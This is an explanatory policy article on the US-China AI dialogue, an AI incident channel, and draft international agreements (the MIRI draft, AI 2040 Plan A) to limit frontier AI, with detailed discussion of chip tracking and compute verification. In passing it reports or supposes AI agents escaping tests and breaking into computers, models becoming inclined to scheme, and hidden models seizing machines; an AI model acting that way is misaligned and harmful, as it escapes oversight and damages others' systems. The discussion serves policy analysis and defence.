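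Bessent made the boldest claim the day after the meeting. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The evidence for this understanding is Bessent's own account. More than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

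If Bessent described the conversation accurately, this understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it may require less human control. An officer who approves a drone swarm's mission and then lets the drones choose their targets is "involved" in the decision without controlling each strike. Outsiders can't tell what the leaders meant, or whether Xi would accept Bessent's version, until the two governments explain it.

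### Did the November round take place?

The public record doesn't show whether the promised AI talks took place. On November 10 Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later the talks were still to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders then discussed AI, but by early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials, with named delegations or an agenda. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately. If neither is true, the governments missed the first deadline they had set themselves.

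### What an incident channel can do

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. From a prompt warning, they could learn that it was an accident, which systems the agent had entered and how to shut it out. Such warnings are useful even to governments that intend to keep racing, which helps explain why the two countries could agree so quickly on a channel for them.

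A government can only warn of incidents it knows about, however. Anthropic discovered several break-ins by its own models only when it searched old records, and state laws give developers days to report an incident. A fast-moving swarm of agents could do damage before any official heard of it. The government that receives a warning may also doubt it, because a country that launched a cyberattack deliberately could blame a runaway model. An honest warning would reveal what a country's models can do and how its safeguards failed, so both governments will sometimes prefer to keep quiet.

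Neither government has publicly defined an incident, said who would staff the channel, or explained what would follow an alert. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other.

Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave the two leaders a quick way to communicate, but did not oblige them to use it. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to notify each other immediately of certain events, such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The United States and China have not announced any comparable duty for AI. The Cold War measures also did little to restrain the arms race, since the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s.

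A channel also has to stay open during a crisis. China cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

### How far is this from a limit on development?

The dialogue could contribute more to a slowdown than the incident channel could. Bessent expects officials to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests might show both governments that a model had reached a dangerous level. To set a limit, they would still have to choose a threshold, promise to stop there and find a way to check each other's compliance. Bessent's speech included no commitment to slow AI development,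 as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

Supporters of the dialogue disagree about how much it should attempt. The industry analyst Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control, but thinks the two governments could define "red lines" for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological dangers, military escalation and the theft of models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that even red lines are too ambitious for the next phase. It recommends frequent meetings between the two governments' technical experts, in which neither side has to trade concessions.

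Such meetings would be more likely to survive a dispute over chips or Taiwan, because the experts would have nothing to bargain over. The meetings could make each country's AI safer and prepare officials for harder talks. But a slowdown is a concession, so the governments would eventually have to negotiate.

Amodei suggested a different order to the UN Security Council on September 23. He would begin with narrow promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and a global alert system would come last. The United States and China have started with an alert system, which is less demanding because they can set it up without promising to refrain from anything.

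### Where the two governments stand on slowing down

Neither government has offered to slow down. Trump talks about winning, and Bessent had ruled out a pause before the talks began. Xi sounds more cooperative on safety. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. But Chinese officials describe the dialogue as a way to promote AI as well as govern it, and a government can favour human control while developing AI as fast as it can. Trump may therefore be roughly right that China, too, wants to leave the pace of development alone.

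Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

According to Roytburg, Xi's main requests in September included looser American export controls on chips. Washington tightened them in November instead. Relaxing the controls is a valuable concession that American negotiators can offer, but each new restriction makes Beijing more suspicious of American motives. Other countries share that suspicion. Pakistan told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

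In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries, including Pakistan but no major Western democracy. The organization appeals to developing countries by promising to share AI, so that they don't have to depend on a few American companies. China would lose some of that appeal if it agreed not to release the weights of its best models.

Another argument for openness is security. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that his staff had tried to use closed American models against the break-in by OpenAI's models, but the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. This is good evidence that defenders need capable models, though a closed model with an exception for trusted defenders might have worked as well. Negotiators could not simply leave open weights out of a deal, because nobody can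 recall a model once it is published.

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but AI companies have better access to the president than the average voter does. The heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX attended the White House dinner during Xi's visit. They don't all want the same thing. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Xi doesn't face competitive elections, but a limit that damaged Chinese industry would hurt him politically too.

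### What other countries are trying

Britain wants to bring more countries into an agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control. In 2027, Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants to use that year to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

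Two elements of the proposal could help governments later set a limit on the speed of AI development, though the proposal does not include one. Disclosure would give governments earlier warning of dangerous models, and independent checks would mean they no longer had to rely on companies' own claims.

American support is doubtful, however, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. The United States and Britain also refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, which China signed. Burnham could probably win Trump over only with voluntary principles, which would add little to what the United States and China accepted at Bletchley. A stricter compact might attract other countries but leave out the largest AI companies. Britain is also unlikely to set an example with its own law, since Burnham has indicated that international principles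 should come before a British AI bill.

Governments have made more formal progress on weapons. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on November 21 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. Experts have two years to draft a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that governments left open whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

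Even a strong treaty of this kind would restrict how armies use AI but leave companies free to train more capable models. But it would require governments to specify in writing how much control a human must have over an attack. That would give the United States and China a chance to formalize what Bessent says their leaders agreed in Shenzhen.

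## What would a settlement contain?

The dialogue that Washington and Beijing opened in September 2026 commits neither government to a limit on AI. Two research groups have described in detail what such a limit could look like. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China let AI improve slowly under joint rules, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both groups think a race could end in human extinction, and both would have governments track nearly every AI chip in the world, but they disagree about what to allow on those chips.

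### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on training runs based on their size. It would ban training new models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would not need approval.

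The upper limit is low, at a tenth of the level at which developers must notify the European Commission. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took about four and five times the limit. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

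To make the limit enforceable, the draft bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10^22. A small unregistered cluster could therefore do some of the training that is supposed to need approval, but would take too long to complete a frontier run.

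A limit on computing power alone would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without permission. A single discovery can save years of work. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

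The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would check that approved mid-sized models used only known methods, because a new method would suggest that somebody had done banned research. Self-driving cars and other specialised systems would stay legal. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

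Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council to govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other countries with power over AI development could join, but the council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that another country might catch up in a couple of years even if the United States and China both paused, so the rest of the world has to take part. Members would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would refuse chips and chip-making equipment to any that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project by other means.

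Scher and colleagues wrote their plan in late 2025 and thought it would work technically if governments adopted it then. It lets companies keep running their existing models, which is safe only while those models can't do much AI research themselves. Once the models can, Scher and colleagues warn, governments will have to control inference too, by more invasive means. By June 2026 Anthropic's model was already writing most of the company's code, so a version that governments signed in 2027 would probably need rules on how developers use existing models.

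### Plan A

The AI Futures Project offers *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a forecast. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The deal in *A Short Summary of AI 2040* begins with both countries declaring their computing power and the whole world suspending the training of new models while negotiators work out the rules. The two governments then take joint control of the chip supply. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, considers this the easy part in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend on one of them. The governments would tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. The forecasters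 expect about 98.5% of existing chips to be found. Owners would move them to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could enter.

When training resumes, frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and training methods. They keep the weights of their best models secret, because a covert project could build on published weights and criminals could remove the safeguards. From the early 2030s, a common ceiling limits how capable any model may be, and both countries raise it at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still compete under the ceiling and sell their models worldwide.

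In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. The authors think that guards, monitoring and sealed data centres could contain an AI at that level even if it had the wrong goals, but they wouldn't expect these measures to contain a superintelligence. Vast numbers of these expert-level AIs work on the alignment problem. If they haven't solved it by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely. If they have, governments give the AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons, while people keep making ordinary policy.

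Other countries join as observers with little say. In return for following the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that the plan doesn't strictly need, since no other country can do much with AI on its own. This view of other countries is harsher than MIRI's, and it may not hold under a plan that makes every algorithm public.

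Under Plan A, computing power grows enormously while governments hold back better algorithms. The countries agree to limit growth in their production of chips and robots to fourfold a year, and by 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The computing cap is roughly 3,000 times what Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. Even with this slowdown, people would see faster change than anyone has ever seen. The American economy nearly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, with a public dividend to replace lost wages.

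The caps exist because small differences in growth compound. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase by a factor of (2.5 / 2)^10, or about nine, in ten years. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, predicts that these caps would be the hardest part to negotiate. China would object to a limit that narrowed its lead in robots, and the United States to one that started from the number each country already had. They would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The review proposes leaving robots out of the main deal and returning to them a year or two later.

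### How the two compare

| | MIRI draft | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build | Reach superintelligence slowly, under shared rules |
| Duration | Possibly decades | About ten years, longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| New general models | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP | Legal beneath a shared, rising ceiling |
| Research on general AI | Illegal if it advances the frontier | Legal but public |
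| Chips | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Licensed data centres, with rapid growth in numbers |
| Who decides | A council led by the United States and China | Each country regulates its own companies and bargains with the others |
| What ends it | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards | Trust in fully aligned AIs, or a collapse of the deal |

The United States would give up its lead under either plan, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge of the MIRI draft. The main benefit of that draft is a lower risk of catastrophe, and hardly anyone would gain economically except firms that sell existing or specialised AI. More groups would gain under Plan A. Chinese companies and smaller American ones could copy the leaders' methods, and the public would get cheaper goods and new medicines. The leading laboratories would lose their main advantage over competitors, and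 Plan A's authors expect them to fight it.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, rejects the arms-control approach. It argues that counting and capping suit weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the chips, factories and talent behind it. It adds that China, being behind, gains whenever everyone else slows down. The first point doesn't make a limit impossible, because chips are at least as easy to count as missiles. But idling chips would sacrifice more than scrapping missiles does, because the chips could have been serving hospitals and factories. Plan A is meant to reduce that loss by letting the chips run, so it relies more heavily on inspectors to know what the chips are being used for.

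The choice between the plans depends mainly on how long a treaty can last. *AI 2040* discusses a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, and advises people to prefer it if they expect the deal to be stable and doubt that more capable AIs would help with safety. It says that even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. Alexander points to the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted about three decades, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, has been in force since 1970. If a deal is likely to be short, that is also a reason to avoid building billions of chips while it lasts.

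### What odds do the authors give their own plan?

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says Plan A's authors put the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, he sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI without such a deal.

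The deal might not last, either. In the discussion below Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, someone answering for the authors put the chance that it would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040 at about 50%. Together, the two estimates imply a 2.5–10% chance that governments make such a deal and keep it in good order until 2040. A deal that broke down in 2038 could still have been worth making if researchers had used the time well. Both estimates are guesses by people who have thought hard about the question, and there is no record of similar treaties to check them against. Scher and colleagues give no odds for the MIRI draft, saying only that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

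### When should governments lift the limits?

A government will hesitate to give up a technology without knowing when it can use it again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with withdrawal by a single country.

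Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used in training, much as in the MIRI draft, and later raise the cap in steps. A good condition for raising it would reflect the danger, leave governments some freedom to change course, be easy to check and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks these qualities in that order, but they can conflict. A fixed expiry date, for example, is easy to check and has plenty of precedents, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe. Companies that expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing to race.

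A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might not share its view of how much risk to accept. Finke suggests that governments could ask the council a narrower question, such as whether researchers have solved a published list of problems. One problem might be to prove mathematically that an AI meets certain safety requirements. But companies with billions at stake would work to satisfy the wording of any such list, whether or not that made their models safe.

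Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint. At its start, the governments would set up a new organisation, which would have until the end of the period to specify the conditions for going on. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just obtained enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead. Most treaties require longer notice. In a sample of 86 international agreements, only 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

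This approach sensibly allows for what nobody knows yet, since a safety test written today would probably look naive in five years. But governments would have to sign before they knew the terms of release, and their dispute over those terms would continue inside the new organisation. The MIRI draft suggests several conditions, including a field of alignment research with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions closely match the danger, but two governments could argue for a long time over whether a consensus exists. Plan A avoids a single big decision by raising its ceiling a little at a time, so that experience with one generation of models can inform the next. This requires many more decisions, any of which can turn into a dispute.

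### Who settles a disagreement?

*AI 2040* illustrates such a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Because all research is public, experts around the world soon notice. The method could be very profitable, but it would undermine the safety system, in which assessors study a model before its release and rely on it not to gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and independent assessors want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, the countries end up banning whatever most of them consider unsafe, weighted by their bargaining power.

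*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half a deal. The proposal describes at length how each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed, but it gives no procedure for settling disagreements before then. Countries usually sign agreements to narrow what they have to fight about. The World Trade Organization, for example, was meant to settle trade disputes by rules, so that the stronger country would not simply get its way. Bargaining by threat also gives no assurance of a wise result, since the country with more leverage wins whether or not it is right about continual learning. The critique suggests this gap would be hard to fill, because two equal members need someone to break a tie and neither would want to give a third country that power.

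Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and still thought they had made the best choice. He offered to adopt a better system if the critic could propose one. Even without one, he argued, public research and case-by-case bargaining would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that governments would not sign without the missing procedure. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be accepting a definite new danger, an economy vulnerable to a rival, to escape one that still seems vague.

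Kokotajlo is right that a company could develop continual learning in secret today, and no president would know there was a reason to call. But this shows only that the deal would be useful once it existed, and doesn't answer the critic's point about signing it.

The 2031 quarrel is also unusually clear. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined a messier case. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new set of training data, and its model then seems slightly cleverer, though standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 employees, who are also handling complaints about biased European models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. Months later there are signs that it makes models more inclined to scheme, and the president has to press the whole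 world to give up a technique already in use. The reader concluded that this kind of regulation could slow research by half at most.

The story is a caricature, but two leaders can settle only a few disputes a year by telephone. *AI 2040* also can't rely on publication to replace regulation. The paper argues that companies will invest less in discoveries that competitors can copy at once. Another reader objected that laboratories gave away most of the great advances in AI, including the transformer, and that this sped the field up. A third said that one of the authors accepted on a podcast that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation.

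The governments could at least agree on whether a new method can be used while they argue about it. If either could suspend a method until both approved it, continual learning would stop at once, and the two presidents would bargain over when to allow it. Each could also abuse that power to delay a rival's best ideas. If a ban needed the consent of both, the method would spread during the talks. The MIRI draft takes the cautious position by banning large training runs and frontier research from the start. Its council of two could deadlock just as easily, but if changes needed both votes, a deadlock would leave the bans in place. The hardest argument would then come at the end, over whether to lift them.

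### Where would the political will come from?

Alexander acknowledges that *AI 2040* gives the United States unusual foresight and has it make only good choices, while other countries behave realistically. The summary of the scenario calls this a fair way to write a hopeful plan, but notes that getting and keeping support for such drastic measures remains a real obstacle. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario before publication, complained of "selective optimism". Readers can't easily tell which events the authors expect and which they only hope for.

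The AI 2040 plan has an alarmed president quickly take charge of the laboratories, reorganise US data centres and commit the country to an international regime for a decade. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls laws and spending, and courts hear claims about property and the constitution. Existing US law supports his objection, since it gives the government no clear power to stop a company from training a model.

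Mowshowitz, who doesn't endorse Plan A but wants people to take it seriously, answers that politics can change abruptly. In January 2020 few people would have believed that governments would soon close most businesses for months and hand out trillions of dollars. This is good evidence that frightened governments can act fast, but weaker evidence for Plan A, because the lockdowns were national and temporary. An AI deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036, and the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran after a change of president.

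Scher and colleagues would build up to their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept now. The new dialogue and incident channel could serve as a first stage. But chips could spread and models improve while the governments gain confidence, which Scher and colleagues give as a reason not to wait. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would postpone the argument over who settles disputes with Beijing, but the first step would still need a president and a Congress willing to regulate.

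## Could each side check that the other complies?

Under both the MIRI draft and *AI 2040*, Washington and Beijing would verify each other's compliance rather than rely on trust. Inspectors would have to find the chips, learn what they are computing, and make sure that researchers aren't doing forbidden work that needs very few chips. They could start counting chips now. Checking what the chips compute without exposing a company's secrets will probably take years of engineering, and inspectors may miss a small enough research project.

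### Where are the chips?

AI needs data, algorithms and chips, but only chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes counting chips, starting at the factories that make them. Production records show how many chips exist, and sales records show who bought them. Inspectors would compare these totals with the chips that owners declare and look for any that are unaccounted for. Satellite images and electricity use provide a further check, because a large data centre needs a lot of power and visible cooling equipment.

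Each kind of evidence makes up for gaps in the others. A sales ledger may not show where a chip went after a resale, and a satellite can photograph a building but not the machines inside. Even together they can leave wide uncertainty, as in Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger site, and an exact number requires someone to count the machines on site.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so hidden chips need not sit together in one conspicuous building. With existing technology, inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips might report their own location, but only if engineers can stop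 owners from tampering with them.

Some of the paperwork needed for such checks already exists. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to identify their customers and vouch for their physical security, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China.

The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would let the two governments find about 98.5% of existing chips. Most of the chips are in giant data centres, and customer records would lead inspectors to many of the rest. A reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a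 violation. The 1.5% left hidden in the first estimate is slightly above the top of that range.

Nobody has done such a search, and the forecasters say that members of their team had different intuitions about it. The estimate also depends on when the diversion starts, because a government that had been buying chips through intermediaries for several years might have hidden more. This is a good reason to start tracking chips before any negotiation, and IFP recommends that the US export control bureau track sales of American chips.

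### What could a hidden project do?

Inspectors could find nearly every chip and still miss enough for a large training run. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors found 98.5% of them, they would miss 300,000. That is nearly four times as many as Horinger probably holds and more than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Running at half their maximum speed, the missing chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^20 operations a second. They would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two hours and reach the Biden administration's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days.

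A large training run does not by itself produce a dangerous lead. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that the forecasters calculated a project with 1.5% of the chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. In the discussion of *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, someone answering for the authors estimated a roughly 10% chance that a covert project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

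A reader of *AI 2040* asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence when, without a deal, the scenario has it arriving about a year after the pause's start date. One of the authors answered that compute drives progress and the covert project would have very little. In the branch where it appears, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research.

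But 500,000 out of 200 million is 0.25%, a sixth of the 1.5% that Alexander describes. In the smaller world of the example, 0.25% would be 50,000 chips, about a thirty-fourth of OpenAI's. If Parrack's relation, in which 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed, held at larger ratios, OpenAI would work only about 2.4 times as fast as a project with 300,000 chips, and about six times as fast as one with 50,000. This applies Parrack's estimate well beyond the case it was made for, and it ignores the difficulties of secrecy. A covert project can't recruit openly, and it would struggle to replace chips that fail, because inspectors would be watching every new one. Still, the estimate of more than a decade looks much more reliable for a hidden share of 0.25% than for 1.5%.

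How well each side could check the other also depends on when the deal begins. One of the forecasters wrote that covert projects would be "much more worrying" if governments waited until deep into an intelligence explosion. By then, a hidden project could start with AI researchers that need no salaries and cannot resign or talk to a journalist.

Under Plan A, one of the two draft settlements, a covert project could read everyone else's published research but would fall further behind as the legal projects added chips. Under the other, a shutdown, no other project would be advancing. One of Plan A's authors thinks 100,000 hidden chips would help a covert project little under Plan A but might help it under a shutdown, if negotiations over restarting dragged on while the project improved its algorithms. A reader replied that a world full of chips and robots would be more dangerous, because a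 hidden model that got ahead would have far more machines to take over. Without them, the reader said, its owner would have to build factories that others could see. The author said it wasn't obvious which would be more dangerous.

### What are the chips doing?

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Under the most developed proposals, a company would declare what it used its chips for and inspectors would check a random sample, much as in a tax audit.

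*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a network tap, a device that reads passing data, to every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the traffic. Inspectors receive the fingerprints, and the company keeps the data.

Later the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the company has to send the data behind them to a secure checking facility. If the company has altered the data, the fingerprints won't match. The facility then runs the declared program again on the recorded input. If this produces the recorded output, the declaration was true for that sample. The inspectors see only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

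Inspectors can re-run a random sample of a company's records instead of all of them. If 1% of the records are false and inspectors re-run 500, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. That chance is almost the same whether the data centre produced a million records or a billion. If only 0.1% are false, 500 checks would catch the company 39% of the time, and inspectors would need about 5,000 for a 99% chance. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, such a system could check whether chips were training models or only running them, and whether they ran only approved models.

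A company might also leave some work out of its declaration, so inspectors have to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At half the chips' peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours, less than 0.8% of that total. To rule out one such run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.2% of the month's chip-hours. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they would have to account for only about 23%. The MIRI draft's low limit may be prudent, but it requires extremely precise accounting at sites where chips often sit idle or break down.

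*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using sensors such as power meters to estimate how much work AI chips did. It also cautions that a technical limit may not make anyone safer, even if a model is proven to have stayed within it.

Another approach is to make some data centres nearly useless for training. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge updates, whereas the text of a model's answer is tiny. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. At 10 megabytes a second, a group would need about 28 hours to send one update for a model with a trillion weights, which is a terabyte at one byte per weight. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to read any code.

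However, researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so the limit might weaken over time. A data centre restricted to inference could also run thousands of copies of an AI system that does AI research. The restriction would be enough for an agreement that limited only training, but governments that wanted to slow automated AI research would also have to know which models were running and for what purpose.

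### How much of this would work today?

Much of the difficulty is in building a checking facility that both countries can trust. The inspectors fear that the company has rigged the facility, and the company fears that the facility will leak its secrets. Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to reduce the problem. The facility would repeat each calculation and cross-check the results, so the only parts both sides would have to trust are simple analogue ones that both can inspect.

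Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum design, with devices added to existing data centres and a checking cluster that can send out very little data. The cost looks modest. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. Traffic between chips inside the building is harder to record. Rodriguez and Cox give Plan A's figures for the whole system as several billion dollars at first, then perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

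Estimates of when it will be ready vary. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology, writes that it would take one to two years. A group led from Oxford was more cautious in 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, asked which agreements governments could verify at once and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

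| Agreement | Verifiable if implemented in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A slowdown would mostly fall under the third row, where the "no" rests on deliberately harsh assumptions. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could train across scattered sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that the rules would cover even military and intelligence work without exposing its secrets. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of development, but that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. So governments in a hurry could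 verify a good deal today if each let the other's inspectors see much more than it would like.

Baker and colleagues would combine six methods: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could defeat the first three, which are technical, until researchers make substantial progress, but that the other three, which rely on people, could start with little preparation. If each method had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch about 98% of violations. In practice some failures would be related. For example, a government that could frighten its engineers out of reporting a violation could probably also coach them for interviews.

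Developers of verification tools also need to know which tools to build. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* explains that some tools can check many rules while others can check only one, and asks companies and governments which claims matter most. The US and Chinese governments could discuss this before agreeing to any limit. IFP recommends that they use their new dialogue to prepare verification measures together.

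### Could inspectors catch forbidden research?

Both draft settlements would restrict research as well as chips, and research is much harder to detect than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. An ordinary household doesn't own that much hardware, but Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

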